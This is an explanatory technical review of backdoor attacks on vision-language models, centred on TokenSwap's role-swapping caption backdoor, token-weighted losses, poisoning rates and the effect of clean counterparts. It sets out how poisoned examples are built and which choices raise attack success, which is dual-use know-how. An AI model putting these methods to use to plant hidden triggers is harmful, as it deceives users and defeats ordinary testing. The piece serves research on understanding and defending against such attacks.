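# Backdoors trained on near-identical poisoned and clean examples, and token-weighted losses that strengthen them

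## Background: how a text-generating model acquires a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to a 2017 attack named BadNets. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training pictures for an image classifier and gave those pictures a false label. The trained classifier then assigned that label to any picture with the patch.

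An attacker can only make a classifier give the wrong label, but with a model that writes text, the attacker can choose how much of a sentence to alter. Many published attacks are fixed-target attacks, in which the triggered model writes the same refusal or inserts the same advertisement whatever the picture shows. *TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller alteration. Its backdoored models name the right objects in a triggered picture but swap their roles, so that a dog chasing a cat becomes a cat chasing a dog. This alteration is hard to spot, but it was also hard to train because of how such models ordinarily learn, so the researchers gave the altered words extra weight in the training loss. The models were small open ones, with language parts of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show how frontier systems would behave.

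### Predicting one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take the caption "a dog chases a cat" and suppose that each word is one token. (Real systems split rarer words and add a marker for the end of the text; the example ignores both.) The probability of the whole caption is the product of five next-token probabilities. For a model that also receives a picture *x* and an instruction *q*, the general form is

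$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x,q)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},x,q).$$

Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicted the caption. The usual choice is the language-modelling loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},x,q).$$

With invented probabilities, the caption works out like this:

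| Caption so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | a | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| a | dog | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| a dog | chases | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| a dog chases | a | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| a dog chases a | cat | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 5.74, so the loss is 1.15. If the model learned to give "chases" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the loss would fall to 0.83. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. Every token counts equally in the average, whether it is an article or the word that matters most to the meaning.

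The left-hand column always holds the correct words. Even if the model would have predicted "puppy" as the second token, training supplies "a dog" as the context for predicting the third. This is teacher forcing, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines as training on prefixes of the true response in place of the model's own output. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) call it the implicit standard for current language models in *Soft Teacher Forcing*. Teacher forcing is fast because the whole caption goes in at once, a mask hides the later tokens from each position, and the model makes all five predictions in parallel.

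When people use the model, there is no correct caption to supply, so the model picks a token, adds it to the input and continues from there. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for later tokens. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It is hard to say how much harm it does in practice. Fahes and colleagues tried scheduled sampling, an older remedy that mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training input, on a model with two billion parameters. The model's accuracy changed by less than two points on each of four mathematics benchmarks.

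In a poisoned example, the attacker's text replaces the correct text. If that text is "a cat chases a dog", the model is given "a cat chases a" when it is trained to predict "dog", which is a fairly natural continuation. In use, the model has to produce the misplaced "cat" itself, from the picture and the trigger.

### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and generates text. It usually has three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into a set of numerical vectors. The adapter, or projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's instruction and generates an answer token by token.

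Most people fine-tune an existing model of this kind rather than train one from nothing, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples and often updating only some of its parts. The benchmark study *BackdoorVLM* (2025) describes freezing the encoder and updating the adapter and the language model as common practice. Zhang and colleagues followed the official recipe for each of the main models they attacked. They updated only the adapter for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, they also trained LoRA modules, small sets of extra parameters, inside the language model. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, also planted a backdoor by changing only the adapter.

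An image trigger can work even when the encoder stays frozen, because the encoder only has to pass on some trace of the patch for the later parts to learn to react to it. *BackdoorVLM* tested how the choice of tuned parts affects a backdoor in the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using a patch trigger and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. When the attacker's goal was a fixed refusal, the backdoor fired on more than 99 per cent of triggered inputs whichever part the researchers tuned. Replacing one concept with another in an otherwise normal answer was harder, and worked on 41 per cent of triggered inputs when they tuned only the encoder, 65 per cent with the adapter and language model, and 77 per cent with all three parts. These results suggest that training almost any part of the model can teach it a stock sentence, but that success with a subtler change depends more on which parts are trained.

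### From poisoned examples to a backdoor

To make a poisoned example, the attacker starts from an ordinary training example, its clean counterpart. The attacker adds the trigger to the picture and alters the answer. Lyu's trigger, for instance, was a pattern of 20 by 20 pixels. The poisoned examples then go into training together with clean ones, and the total loss has a term for each group:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average loss on clean examples}+\lambda\times\text{average loss on poisoned examples}.$$

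The factor λ sets how much the poisoned group counts. With λ at 1, both groups get the same treatment.

Training on both versions produces two distinct behaviours, rather than a blend, because a model that responds to the patch can reach a lower loss than one that ignores it. Suppose the training set contains the dog-and-cat picture twice, once clean and once with the patch and the swapped caption, and consider only the second word of the caption. To a model that ignores the patch, the two pictures are effectively the same, but the correct word is "dog" for the clean one and "cat" for the patched one. The best it can do is give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that token every time. A model that responds to the patch can give the correct word a probability near 1 in both cases, which brings its loss on that token close to zero. Since training moves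 towards lower loss, it favours the model that responds to the patch. The clean examples preserve the normal behaviour, because any shift towards "cat" on pictures without a patch raises the loss on them.

By that argument, training pushes the model towards learning the backdoor, but the push may be too weak. In *BackdoorVLM*, a small image patch at a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent produced no triggered refusals in LLaVA-1.5. At 5 per cent, the same kind of patch triggered refusals almost every time.

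The standard measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. The ASR means little without the same figure for inputs that lack the trigger, since a model that showed the behaviour on every input would score 100 per cent without having a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* tried to train LLaVA-1.5 to comply with harmful requests whenever the image contained a patch. The model complied on 32 per cent of triggered inputs but also on 26 per cent of inputs without the trigger, so the patch had little effect. When the trigger was a pattern blended across the whole image, the rates were 95 per cent with the trigger and zero without it.

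Utility is the quality of the model's answers on clean inputs. Researchers usually score captions by their overlap with captions that people wrote, and answers to questions by their agreement with reference answers. An attacker wants to preserve utility because a drop might reveal the backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5's captioning score rose from 106 to about 126 after poisoned fine-tuning. This doesn't show that poisoning improves captions, because the baseline was the model before any fine-tuning, and the researchers warn that the score shifts with the style of the answers. The question-answering score, which fell from 76.7 to about 75, is probably the better guide.

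The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker poisons, but papers calculate it from different totals. Zhang and colleagues use a default rate of 50 per cent, measured against 3,000 captions they had already selected as suitable for swapping. The 1 per cent rate in *BackdoorVLM* refers to a fine-tuning set built around 20,000 clean examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a text model of 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, or 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

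Souly and colleagues also give a reason to distrust poisoning rates, because the success of their backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and not on their share of the data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. However, their backdoor made the model write gibberish, which is very different from a normal continuation, so the 250 figure may not apply to a backdoor that swaps two words.

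### Two kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do about a weak training signal depends on what the attacker controls. A data poisoner can alter training data but does not control the training. *CBV* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models, assumes such an attacker, who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for others to download it, without knowing the victim's architecture or parameters. Souly and colleagues make a similar assumption and identify the public web and outside contractors who write fine-tuning data as possible routes for poisoned data.

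A malicious provider runs the training and hands over the finished model. NIST notes that this can happen when an organisation outsources its training to a more powerful entity such as a cloud service. The provider can do everything a data poisoner can, and can also choose which parts of the model to update, for how long, and with what loss. In the formula above, the provider can change both λ and the loss, while a data poisoner is limited to λ = 1 and the loss the victim uses.

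Much of the research on vision-language models assumes the attacker has these larger powers. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks because most require the attacker to access the model's internals or modify the training objective, which limits their use when the attacker can do neither. Lyu assumes the attacker has access to all the training data and the training process. Zhang and colleagues assume the same, and their method requires it because an attacker who only uploads a dataset cannot make the victim's training code weight certain words more heavily.

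A data poisoner therefore has to rely on the examples themselves to teach the backdoor, and the subtler the alteration, the less they teach. "A dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" have the same word in three of their five positions, and the model learns almost nothing about the trigger from those three words. *BackdoorVLM* offers some evidence of this difficulty. With text triggers at a rate of about 1 per cent, LLaVA-1.5 produced the fixed refusal every time, but made the attacker's concept substitution on only 53 to 73 per cent of triggered inputs. The comparison is loose because the two goals differ in more than the number of words they change. In the case Zhang and colleagues study, only two tokens change, and they are different tokens in each caption. The researchers call the resulting behaviour "hard to learn".

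## How poisoned examples that differ by a few words are made

A fixed-target attack is fairly easy to teach because every poisoned example contains the same set text. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way write the set text with unusually high confidence when the trigger appears, which a defender can check for. They suspect that the models memorise the text, since large models have ample capacity and the text recurs often in the training data. People who read the output may also notice the set text, especially if it has nothing to do with the picture.

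To avoid both problems, an attacker can alter less of each answer and change different words in different answers. The invented examples below show four kinds of target for a picture whose true caption is "a dog chases a cat".

| Target | Answer to the triggered picture | What changes | Same new words every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replacement | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Everything | Yes |
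| Inserted phrase | "A dog chases a cat. Fly with Sunny Air." | Four added words | Yes |
| Fixed word substitution | "A dog chases a rabbit." | One word | Yes |
| Sentence-dependent swap | "A cat chases a dog." | Two words | No |

Zhang and colleagues classify MABA and VL-Trojan as whole-replacement attacks, and TrojVLM, VLOOD and the token-level attack BadToken as insertion attacks. In a fixed word substitution, such as the concept substitution in *BackdoorVLM*, most of the answer stays true, but the attacker uses the same pair of words every time. If every "cat" becomes "rabbit", the model can learn much of the backdoor by making "rabbit" more probable whenever the patch is present.

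The swap changes one word more than the substitution does, but it has no such recurring word. The misplaced word is "cat" in one caption and "grass" in another. The attacker fixes only a rule, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$t^*=\text{swap}(t,s,o),$$

where *t* is the true caption, *s* its subject, *o* its object and *t\** the caption with those two exchanged. The swapped caption contains exactly the same words as the true one. To produce it, the model has to find the word that would ordinarily come last and write it first, and making any particular word more probable across the board won't do that.

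The researchers targeted roles partly because errors in them could matter. They imagine a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, or a content filter that confuses the aggressor in a video with the victim. But their experiments used captions of ordinary photographs.

### From a caption to a poisoned example

Zhang and colleagues started with human-written captions from three public photograph collections, Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MSCOCO. They ran the captions through a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, and kept those with a noun as subject and a direct object. This excludes "A man sits on a bench", where "bench" is the object of the preposition "on", and "two dogs on a beach", which has no verb.

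Suppose one of the remaining captions is "a brown dog chases a white cat". The parser marks "dog" as the subject and "cat" as the direct object. The attacker stamps the trigger on the picture, by default a patch of random noise at a random position, but doesn't change the user's instruction, which for LLaVA-1.5 was "Describe this image in a short sentence." The attacker then swaps the two nouns, which gives "a brown cat chases a white dog". The other five words, including the adjectives, stay in place, so the caption now has the animals' colours wrong as well as their roles.

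Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as preserving grammaticality, but a literal swap of two nouns does so only when both fit the articles, numerals and verb around them. Many captions about people and animals meet this condition, but many others don't. Their own example contrasts "a horse is eating grass" with "a grass is eating horse", where the article is in front of the wrong noun. "Two dogs chase a ball" would become the even less grammatical "two ball chase a dogs".

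The poisoned examples make up one of three subsets in the training data:

$$\mathcal{D}_t=\mathcal{D}'_p\cup\mathcal{D}'\cup\mathcal{D}_c.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'_p$ contains the poisoned examples, $\mathcal{D}'$ contains their clean counterparts, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a sample of other clean data. The chase photograph therefore appears twice, once with the patch and the swapped caption, and once without the patch and with its true caption. If the attacker left out the clean counterpart, the photograph would appear only with the swapped caption, and the model could lower its loss by memorising the photograph instead of reacting to the patch.

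The default poisoning rate of 50 per cent appears to be a share of the 3,000 suitable captions, though the researchers don't state this. They also test rates of 70 and 90 per cent, which can't be shares of the whole training set because every poisoned example is paired with a clean counterpart. If so, the default training set has 1,500 poisoned examples, 1,500 clean counterparts and some further clean data.

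### Why roles are a weak spot

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for the swap from a known weakness in CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn pictures and captions into vectors. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's contrastive training adjusts both encoders on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

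Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that the encoders can do well in contrastive training without learning who does what to whom. If only one caption in the batch mentions both a horse and grass, the encoders can match it to its picture from the objects alone. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections, most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before.

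They also built a direct test of nearly 24,000 cases, in which the model had to choose between a true caption and the same caption with its two objects swapped. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right on 56 per cent of spatial relations, such as "behind", and 61 per cent of verbs, such as "eating". BLIP, another model of the period, scored 66 per cent on spatial relations and 56 per cent on verbs. These results are old, but the models attacked in the TokenSwap experiments are of roughly the same generation.

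Zhang and colleagues also took pairs of pictures that show the same objects in different arrangements and compared the two image vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.995 for pairs that swapped left and right, 0.955 for "on" versus "under", and 0.902 for "in front of" versus "behind". When they instead used image-editing models to turn the man in a photograph into a woman and leave everything else unchanged, the similarity was 0.317.

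The three high figures fit the older findings. The low one, 0.317, is harder to trust because it is very low for two pictures that are meant to differ only in one person. The editing may have changed more than intended. The pairs also came from different collections, and all three relations are spatial, while the attack mostly concerns actions.

Two vectors can also be nearly parallel and still differ in a way that a later part of the model can use. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this with colours and other attributes in synthetic scenes that contain two objects. CLIP chose correctly between "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle" 50 to 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. But a linear classifier trained to read a given object's attribute from the image vector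 alone was right 95 to 99 per cent of the time, where chance was 12 to 25 per cent. So the image vector contains the information about which attribute belongs to which object, and CLIP fails at matching images to text.

Their study leaves out spatial relations, and attributes are different from roles, so it doesn't settle what CLIP encodes about a chase. But it does show that the claim that the encoder cannot distinguish who is chasing whom is too strong. A vision-language model passes the encoder's output to a language model without comparing it with a caption vector, so it may recover details that caption-matching tests miss. In the TokenSwap experiments, the unpoisoned models didn't swap the roles in any of the test captions. The encoder may have passed on enough information, or the language model may have defaulted to the likelier arrangement, such as a horse eating grass.

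Zhang and colleagues cite a control experiment as evidence that the weak encoding helps their attack. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a subject, a verb and an object, asked it to write a sentence with them, and trained it to swap the two nouns when the patch was present. The model never learned to swap when they replaced every picture with a plain black image and added the patch to the poisoned ones. With real photographs, they report an ASR of 89 per cent.

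This control doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that weak encoding of relations in particular is what matters, because a black image removes the objects as well as their relations. The comparison figure of 89 per cent is also doubtful. The paper attributes it to its captioning results on MSCOCO, but those results list 74 per cent for this model, and 89 per cent is the model's result on Flickr8k. The contrast may therefore be between two different tasks.

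They also give a geometric argument. Suppose that the image vector for a picture of objects A and B is roughly

$$v(A,B)\approx u_A+u_B+\varepsilon\,r(A,B),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ represent the objects, $r$ represents how they relate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Suppose also that caption vectors have the same form. Exchanging A and B in the caption then alters only the term with $\varepsilon$, so the swapped caption fits the picture almost as well as the true one. Replacing B with an object that isn't in the picture removes one of the large terms, and the fit gets much worse. The researchers conclude that the model needs only a small adjustment to learn the swap.

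The argument depends mainly on $\varepsilon$ being small, which it assumes rather than shows. It also models training as pulling image vectors towards caption vectors, whereas the models in the experiments learn by predicting tokens. In the derivation, the gradient, which is the push that training gives to the parameters, is much smaller for a swap than for a new object. The researchers interpret this as a short distance to travel, but a small gradient also means that training pushes the parameters weakly, which counts against the argument even if its assumptions hold.

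### A subtle answer does not need a subtle trigger

A backdoor can be inconspicuous in the model's input without being inconspicuous in its output, and vice versa. TokenSwap's answers are hard to spot, but its default trigger is a patch of noise that anyone looking at the picture could see.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* uses a mismatch between the question and the picture as the trigger. For example, a user asks what colour tie the dog is wearing when the picture shows a cat. A user could easily make that mistake innocently, but the backdoored model answers with the single word "Bomb".

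Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, also disguise the input. Their trigger is an unusual but legitimate way to write code, such as a "while" loop where most programmers would use a "for" loop. The program does the same thing either way, and a reviewer may see the choice as a matter of style. The model's answer can still be plainly false, for example that defective code has no defect.

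The trigger and the answer can be varied independently. Zhang and colleagues kept the same swap and tried six triggers for BLIP-2 on Flickr8k. The middle column below gives the ASR with their weighted loss. The last column gives the ASR with the ordinary language-modelling loss for the four triggers that have results for both.

| Trigger | ASR, weighted loss | ASR, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (default) | 91.41% | 81.25% |
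| Black patch | 87.50% | – |
| Noise blended over the whole picture | 92.19% | 82.00% |
| Cartoon cat blended over the whole picture | 85.16% | 75.00% |
| SIG (a faint pattern of stripes) | 81.25% | 69.53% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) | 92.19% | – |

With the weighted loss, every trigger worked on more than four fifths of the pictures. SIG, the weakest trigger, scored about 10 points below the default patch. No alternative beat the default by a full point with either loss, while switching to the weighted loss added 10 to 12 points for each of the four triggers. The trigger's form was therefore probably not the main obstacle here. The rates in the middle column are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test on 128 pictures. If so, the default patch and the two best triggers differ by one picture.

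The trigger's form can matter far more when poisoned examples are scarcer. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* also tested older triggers on four models, with 250 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones and "Bomb" as the target. A small white square in the corner of the picture produced the target on fewer than 3 per cent of triggered inputs in every case, while an image blended over the whole picture produced it on at least 97 per cent. The target was so simple that the models must have had trouble picking up the white square. TokenSwap's models had about six times as many poisoned examples, and for them the two words in the answer were harder to learn than the trigger.

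## Why a small difference is hard to learn

In image classifiers, backdoors are usually easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each attack, they poisoned 10 per cent of the training pictures and trained a network on the result. The loss on the poisoned pictures always fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes.

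Their explanation is that some clean pictures are hard to classify, while the attack attaches the same pattern to the same label every time, so the network has only one simple link to learn. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found that the loss fell faster on poisoned pictures in most cases, and that the gap was bigger with more poisoned pictures or a stronger trigger. But in some runs with BadNets, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, even though the backdoor ended up working well. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also treats faster learning as the general case, but notes that some clean examples end training with a loss as low as that of the poisoned ones.

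A swapped caption offers the model no such simple link, which makes the swap harder to learn, but not impossible. With the ordinary loss, the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked swapped the roles on 39 to 86 per cent of triggered pictures, depending on the model and the dataset. We need to explain why training did not produce the swap in the other captions.

The difficulty has four plausible causes: few tokens carry the signal, the model initially assigns a higher probability to the ordinary wording, the changed words vary, and each clean counterpart trains the model to give the opposite answer to almost the same input.

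### Few tokens carry the signal

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the papers. A poisoned caption has 12 tokens, two of them changed. The model gives each changed token a probability of 0.02 and each unchanged token 0.6, so a changed token has a loss of 3.91 and an unchanged one a loss of 0.51. The table compares this caption with a 200-token answer that also has two changed tokens.

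| | 12-token caption | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the two changed tokens | 7.82 | 7.82 |
| Loss from all other tokens | 5.11 | 101.14 |
| Changed tokens' share of the loss | 60% | 7% |
| Changed tokens' share of the push on the scores | 33% | 2% |

The last row is there because training follows the gradient, and a token's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the loss. A model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, training pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. This strength is 0.98 for a changed token and 0.4 for an unchanged one, so the total push from ten unchanged tokens is about twice that from the two changed ones.

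The changed tokens' share of the loss also shifts during training. Once the model has learned the style of the captions, it might give the unchanged tokens a probability of 0.9 while still giving the changed tokens only 0.02. The changed tokens would then supply 88 per cent of the loss in the short caption and 27 per cent in the long answer. So even the ordinary loss comes increasingly from the tokens the model still predicts poorly.

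Dilution is therefore a good explanation for a weak backdoor in long answers, but not in short captions. Zhang and colleagues trained on single-sentence captions, where the changed words should already have made up a large share of the loss.

A model can also learn a backdoor from a small number of tokens. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples whose whole answer is a word of compliance such as "Sure", with no harmful content. Fine-tuning on a few of these examples was enough to make the model continue with harmful text. One token was sufficient in that case, but it was the entire answer and was the same in every example.

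### The model starts out expecting the ordinary wording

Zhang and colleagues plotted the average probability that their models gave to the changed and unchanged tokens in poisoned answers. An unpoisoned model gave the changed tokens a very low probability and the unchanged tokens a much higher one. During backdoor training with the ordinary loss, the average for the changed tokens stayed low compared with fixed-target attacks. It rose faster when the researchers gave those tokens more weight in the loss.

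A low starting probability matters because a model often writes whichever token is most probable. Suppose an unpoisoned model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.02 after "a". Training then raises "cat" to 0.4 on patched pictures, while "dog" falls to 0.5. The loss on "cat" has dropped from 3.91 to 0.92, but a model that picks the most probable token still writes "a dog chases a cat". This picture doesn't add to the ASR until "cat" overtakes "dog".

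Fixed targets start with a low probability too. "Sorry" is a very unlikely first word for a caption, probably less likely than the wrong animal, but models still learn to write it. Improbable target tokens also produce the largest gradients. A low starting probability therefore can't fully explain the difference between learning a refusal and learning a swap. The words after the first unlikely one may also matter. Once a model has written "Sorry, I", the rest of a stock refusal is easy to predict, and every poisoned example begins the same way.

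A swapped caption also becomes easier to predict after its first changed word, at least during training. Teacher forcing supplies the misplaced "cat", so "dog" is a likely next noun whether or not the model has reacted to the patch. Only the first noun requires the model to use the trigger. In the earlier invented example, if the probability of "dog" is 0.3 instead of 0.02, its loss is 1.20, and the first noun alone accounts for 38 per cent of the loss in the 12-token caption and less than 4 per cent in the 200-token answer. The argument is weaker for captions such as "a grass is eating horse", which are odd throughout.

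If this is right, the published confidence curves are hard to interpret because they average over both changed nouns. Some of the rise may come from the second noun, which the model could predict without the trigger. Separate curves for the two nouns would show how much. When the model generates text, the swap depends on the first noun. If the model has already written "a dog chases a", it has missed the swap, and having learned the second half perfectly doesn't help.

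### The changed words vary

If the number of changed words were the main obstacle, changing one word to the same new word every time should also be hard to learn. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious provider and trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to describe triggered pictures as usual, except for one such substitution. Their training loss gave the changed word no more weight than the surrounding words.

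| Word pair | ASR, LLaVA-1.5 | ASR, MiniGPT |
|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | 98% | 90% |
| bird → airplane | 96% | 88% |
| cat → pig | 100% | 96% |
| car → ship | 95% | 91% |
| apple → elephant | 98% | 86% |

The instruction was to give a detailed description, so the substituted word was probably a small part of each answer, but the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 never fell below 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues got 68 to 84 per cent for swaps on the same model with the ordinary loss. On its face, this suggests that variation matters more than the number of changed words.

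A plausible explanation is that with a fixed pair such as "dog" and "cat", every poisoned example raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" when the patch is present, and these changes accumulate. *BackdoorBench* similarly suggests that because a classifier's poisoned examples all lead to one class, their updates should point in more similar directions than those of clean examples. With swaps, one caption raises "cat", the next raises "ball", and a third may lower "cat" again because the cat is now doing the chasing, so the changes can partly cancel.

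The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of varying the change. Yuan and colleagues trained every part of the model, including the image encoder. When they froze the encoder, the ASR fell from 98 to 26 per cent for "dog" and "cat", and from 100 to 48 per cent for adding a fixed sentence with a web address. Zhang and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen throughout, yet their swaps had a higher ASR than either of these frozen-encoder results. This is more likely because the frozen encoder passed on too little about the logo that Yuan and colleagues used as their trigger than because a varying change is easier to learn than a fixed one, or even than a fixed sentence.

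The answers also differed. Yuan and colleagues had the victim model write detailed captions, then changed one word in each. The model would already have assigned the unchanged words a fairly high probability, so more of the loss would come from the changed word. Zhang and colleagues used captions written by people, so the model first had to learn that style.

Nor are fixed pairs always easy, as the mixed results for concept substitution in *BackdoorVLM* showed. Yuan and colleagues also ran a plain BadNets version with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent of their training set, and it substituted "cat" for "dog" only 42 per cent of the time. (That last figure needs some caution, since two other scores in the same row are identical to those of an unrelated run with an ASR of 92 per cent, which looks like a copying error.)

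Neither study tested the effect of varying the words while keeping the model, the pictures, the trigger and the number of changed words the same. Variation is a plausible cause and probably the most important difference between a swap and a fixed substitution, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### The clean counterpart teaches the opposite answer

Many backdoor datasets pair triggered inputs with nearly identical clean ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a typical case with 400 poisoned and 400 clean harmful instructions. The poisoned ones contain the trigger word "BadMagic" and have compliant answers, while the clean ones have refusals. The inputs differ by one word, but the answers have almost nothing in common. With a swapped caption, both the inputs and the answers are nearly the same.

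A toy model helps to show what the counterparts do. It is an illustration made for this purpose and leaves out nearly everything about a real network. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the swapped noun first, and let

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c\,s,$$

where *s* is 1 if the picture has the patch and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* is the model's general tendency to swap, and *c* is the extra tendency that the patch adds. Only *c* makes a backdoor. At the start, *b* is −3.9 and *c* is 0, so *p* is 0.02 on every picture.

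A poisoned example pushes *b* and *c* up, each with a strength of 1 − *p*. A clean counterpart pushes *b* down with a strength equal to *p* on clean pictures, and has no effect on *c* because *s* is 0. At first the upward push is 0.98 on both numbers and the downward push on *b* is only 0.02, so the model moves towards swapping everywhere. The downward push grows as swaps on clean pictures become more probable. With equal numbers of both kinds of example and small steps, *p* on clean pictures peaks at about 17 per cent, by which time *p* on patched pictures has reached 83 per cent. After that *b* falls and *c* keeps rising, so the two probabilities move further apart.

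In this version the counterparts cause little delay, but they cause a long one if the patch leaves only a faint trace in the features that reach the language model. If *s* is 0.2 on patched pictures, the push on *c* is a fifth as strong and each increase in *c* counts for a fifth as much in the formula, so the part that depends on the trigger grows 25 times more slowly. Meanwhile *b* rises until the counterparts stop it, at a point where the model gives each noun a probability of about one half with or without the patch. The model stays near that point for a long time. The optimizers people use for fine-tuning rescale each parameter's updates, which would probably shorten the delay.

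Two results in *BadToken* fit this pattern. Without the loss on clean examples, the model wrote "cat" for "dog" on every triggered picture, but also on 90 per cent of clean ones. It had learned the substitution but had hardly learned to limit it to triggered pictures, as the toy model would if nothing pushed *b* back. With the clean loss but only 500 training examples, it made the substitution on 45 per cent of triggered pictures and 35 per cent of clean ones. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 97 and 3 per cent, so the model seems to have learned the substitution before it learned to make it only when the trigger was present.

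So clean counterparts oppose the poisoned examples and also force the model to use the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the second effect is much larger. They told a text model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72 per cent of test prompts from Michael in German and none of the prompts from anyone else. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as on the larger mixture didn't produce any German.

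They explain this with a regression model that resembles the toy model above. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the German. Fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to where it started, and crediting the task requires a smaller change than crediting a single name. The model credits the task, and since an ordinary chat involves no lists, nothing happens there. Clean lists without the name show that the task isn't responsible. With one symbol renamed, the predicted strength of the trait in chats that contain the trigger is

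$$L=\frac{1}{1+h/n_p+h/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The larger the constants *a* and *h* are, the harder it is for the model to learn to rely on the task and the trigger, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *h* = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

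The experiments support the view that a close match matters. In another test, Clarke and colleagues trained models on obsolete names for American birds, and the models began to answer general questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Clean data with the modern names of the same species strengthened this effect most, while general instruction data did not change it.

TokenSwap's clean counterparts may therefore help the backdoor as well as hinder it. But the result doesn't transfer directly, because Clarke and colleagues mostly looked for the trait outside the training task. In their experiment with handwritten digits, they put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. On patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they never poisoned, the classifier answered 7 only 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent.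 On patched pictures of 0 to 4, it almost always answered 7 with or without the clean data. TokenSwap's main tests are closer to this last case, since the models write captions in both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and the trigger but don't report a run without the counterparts, so it isn't known whether those examples raise or lower the ASR.

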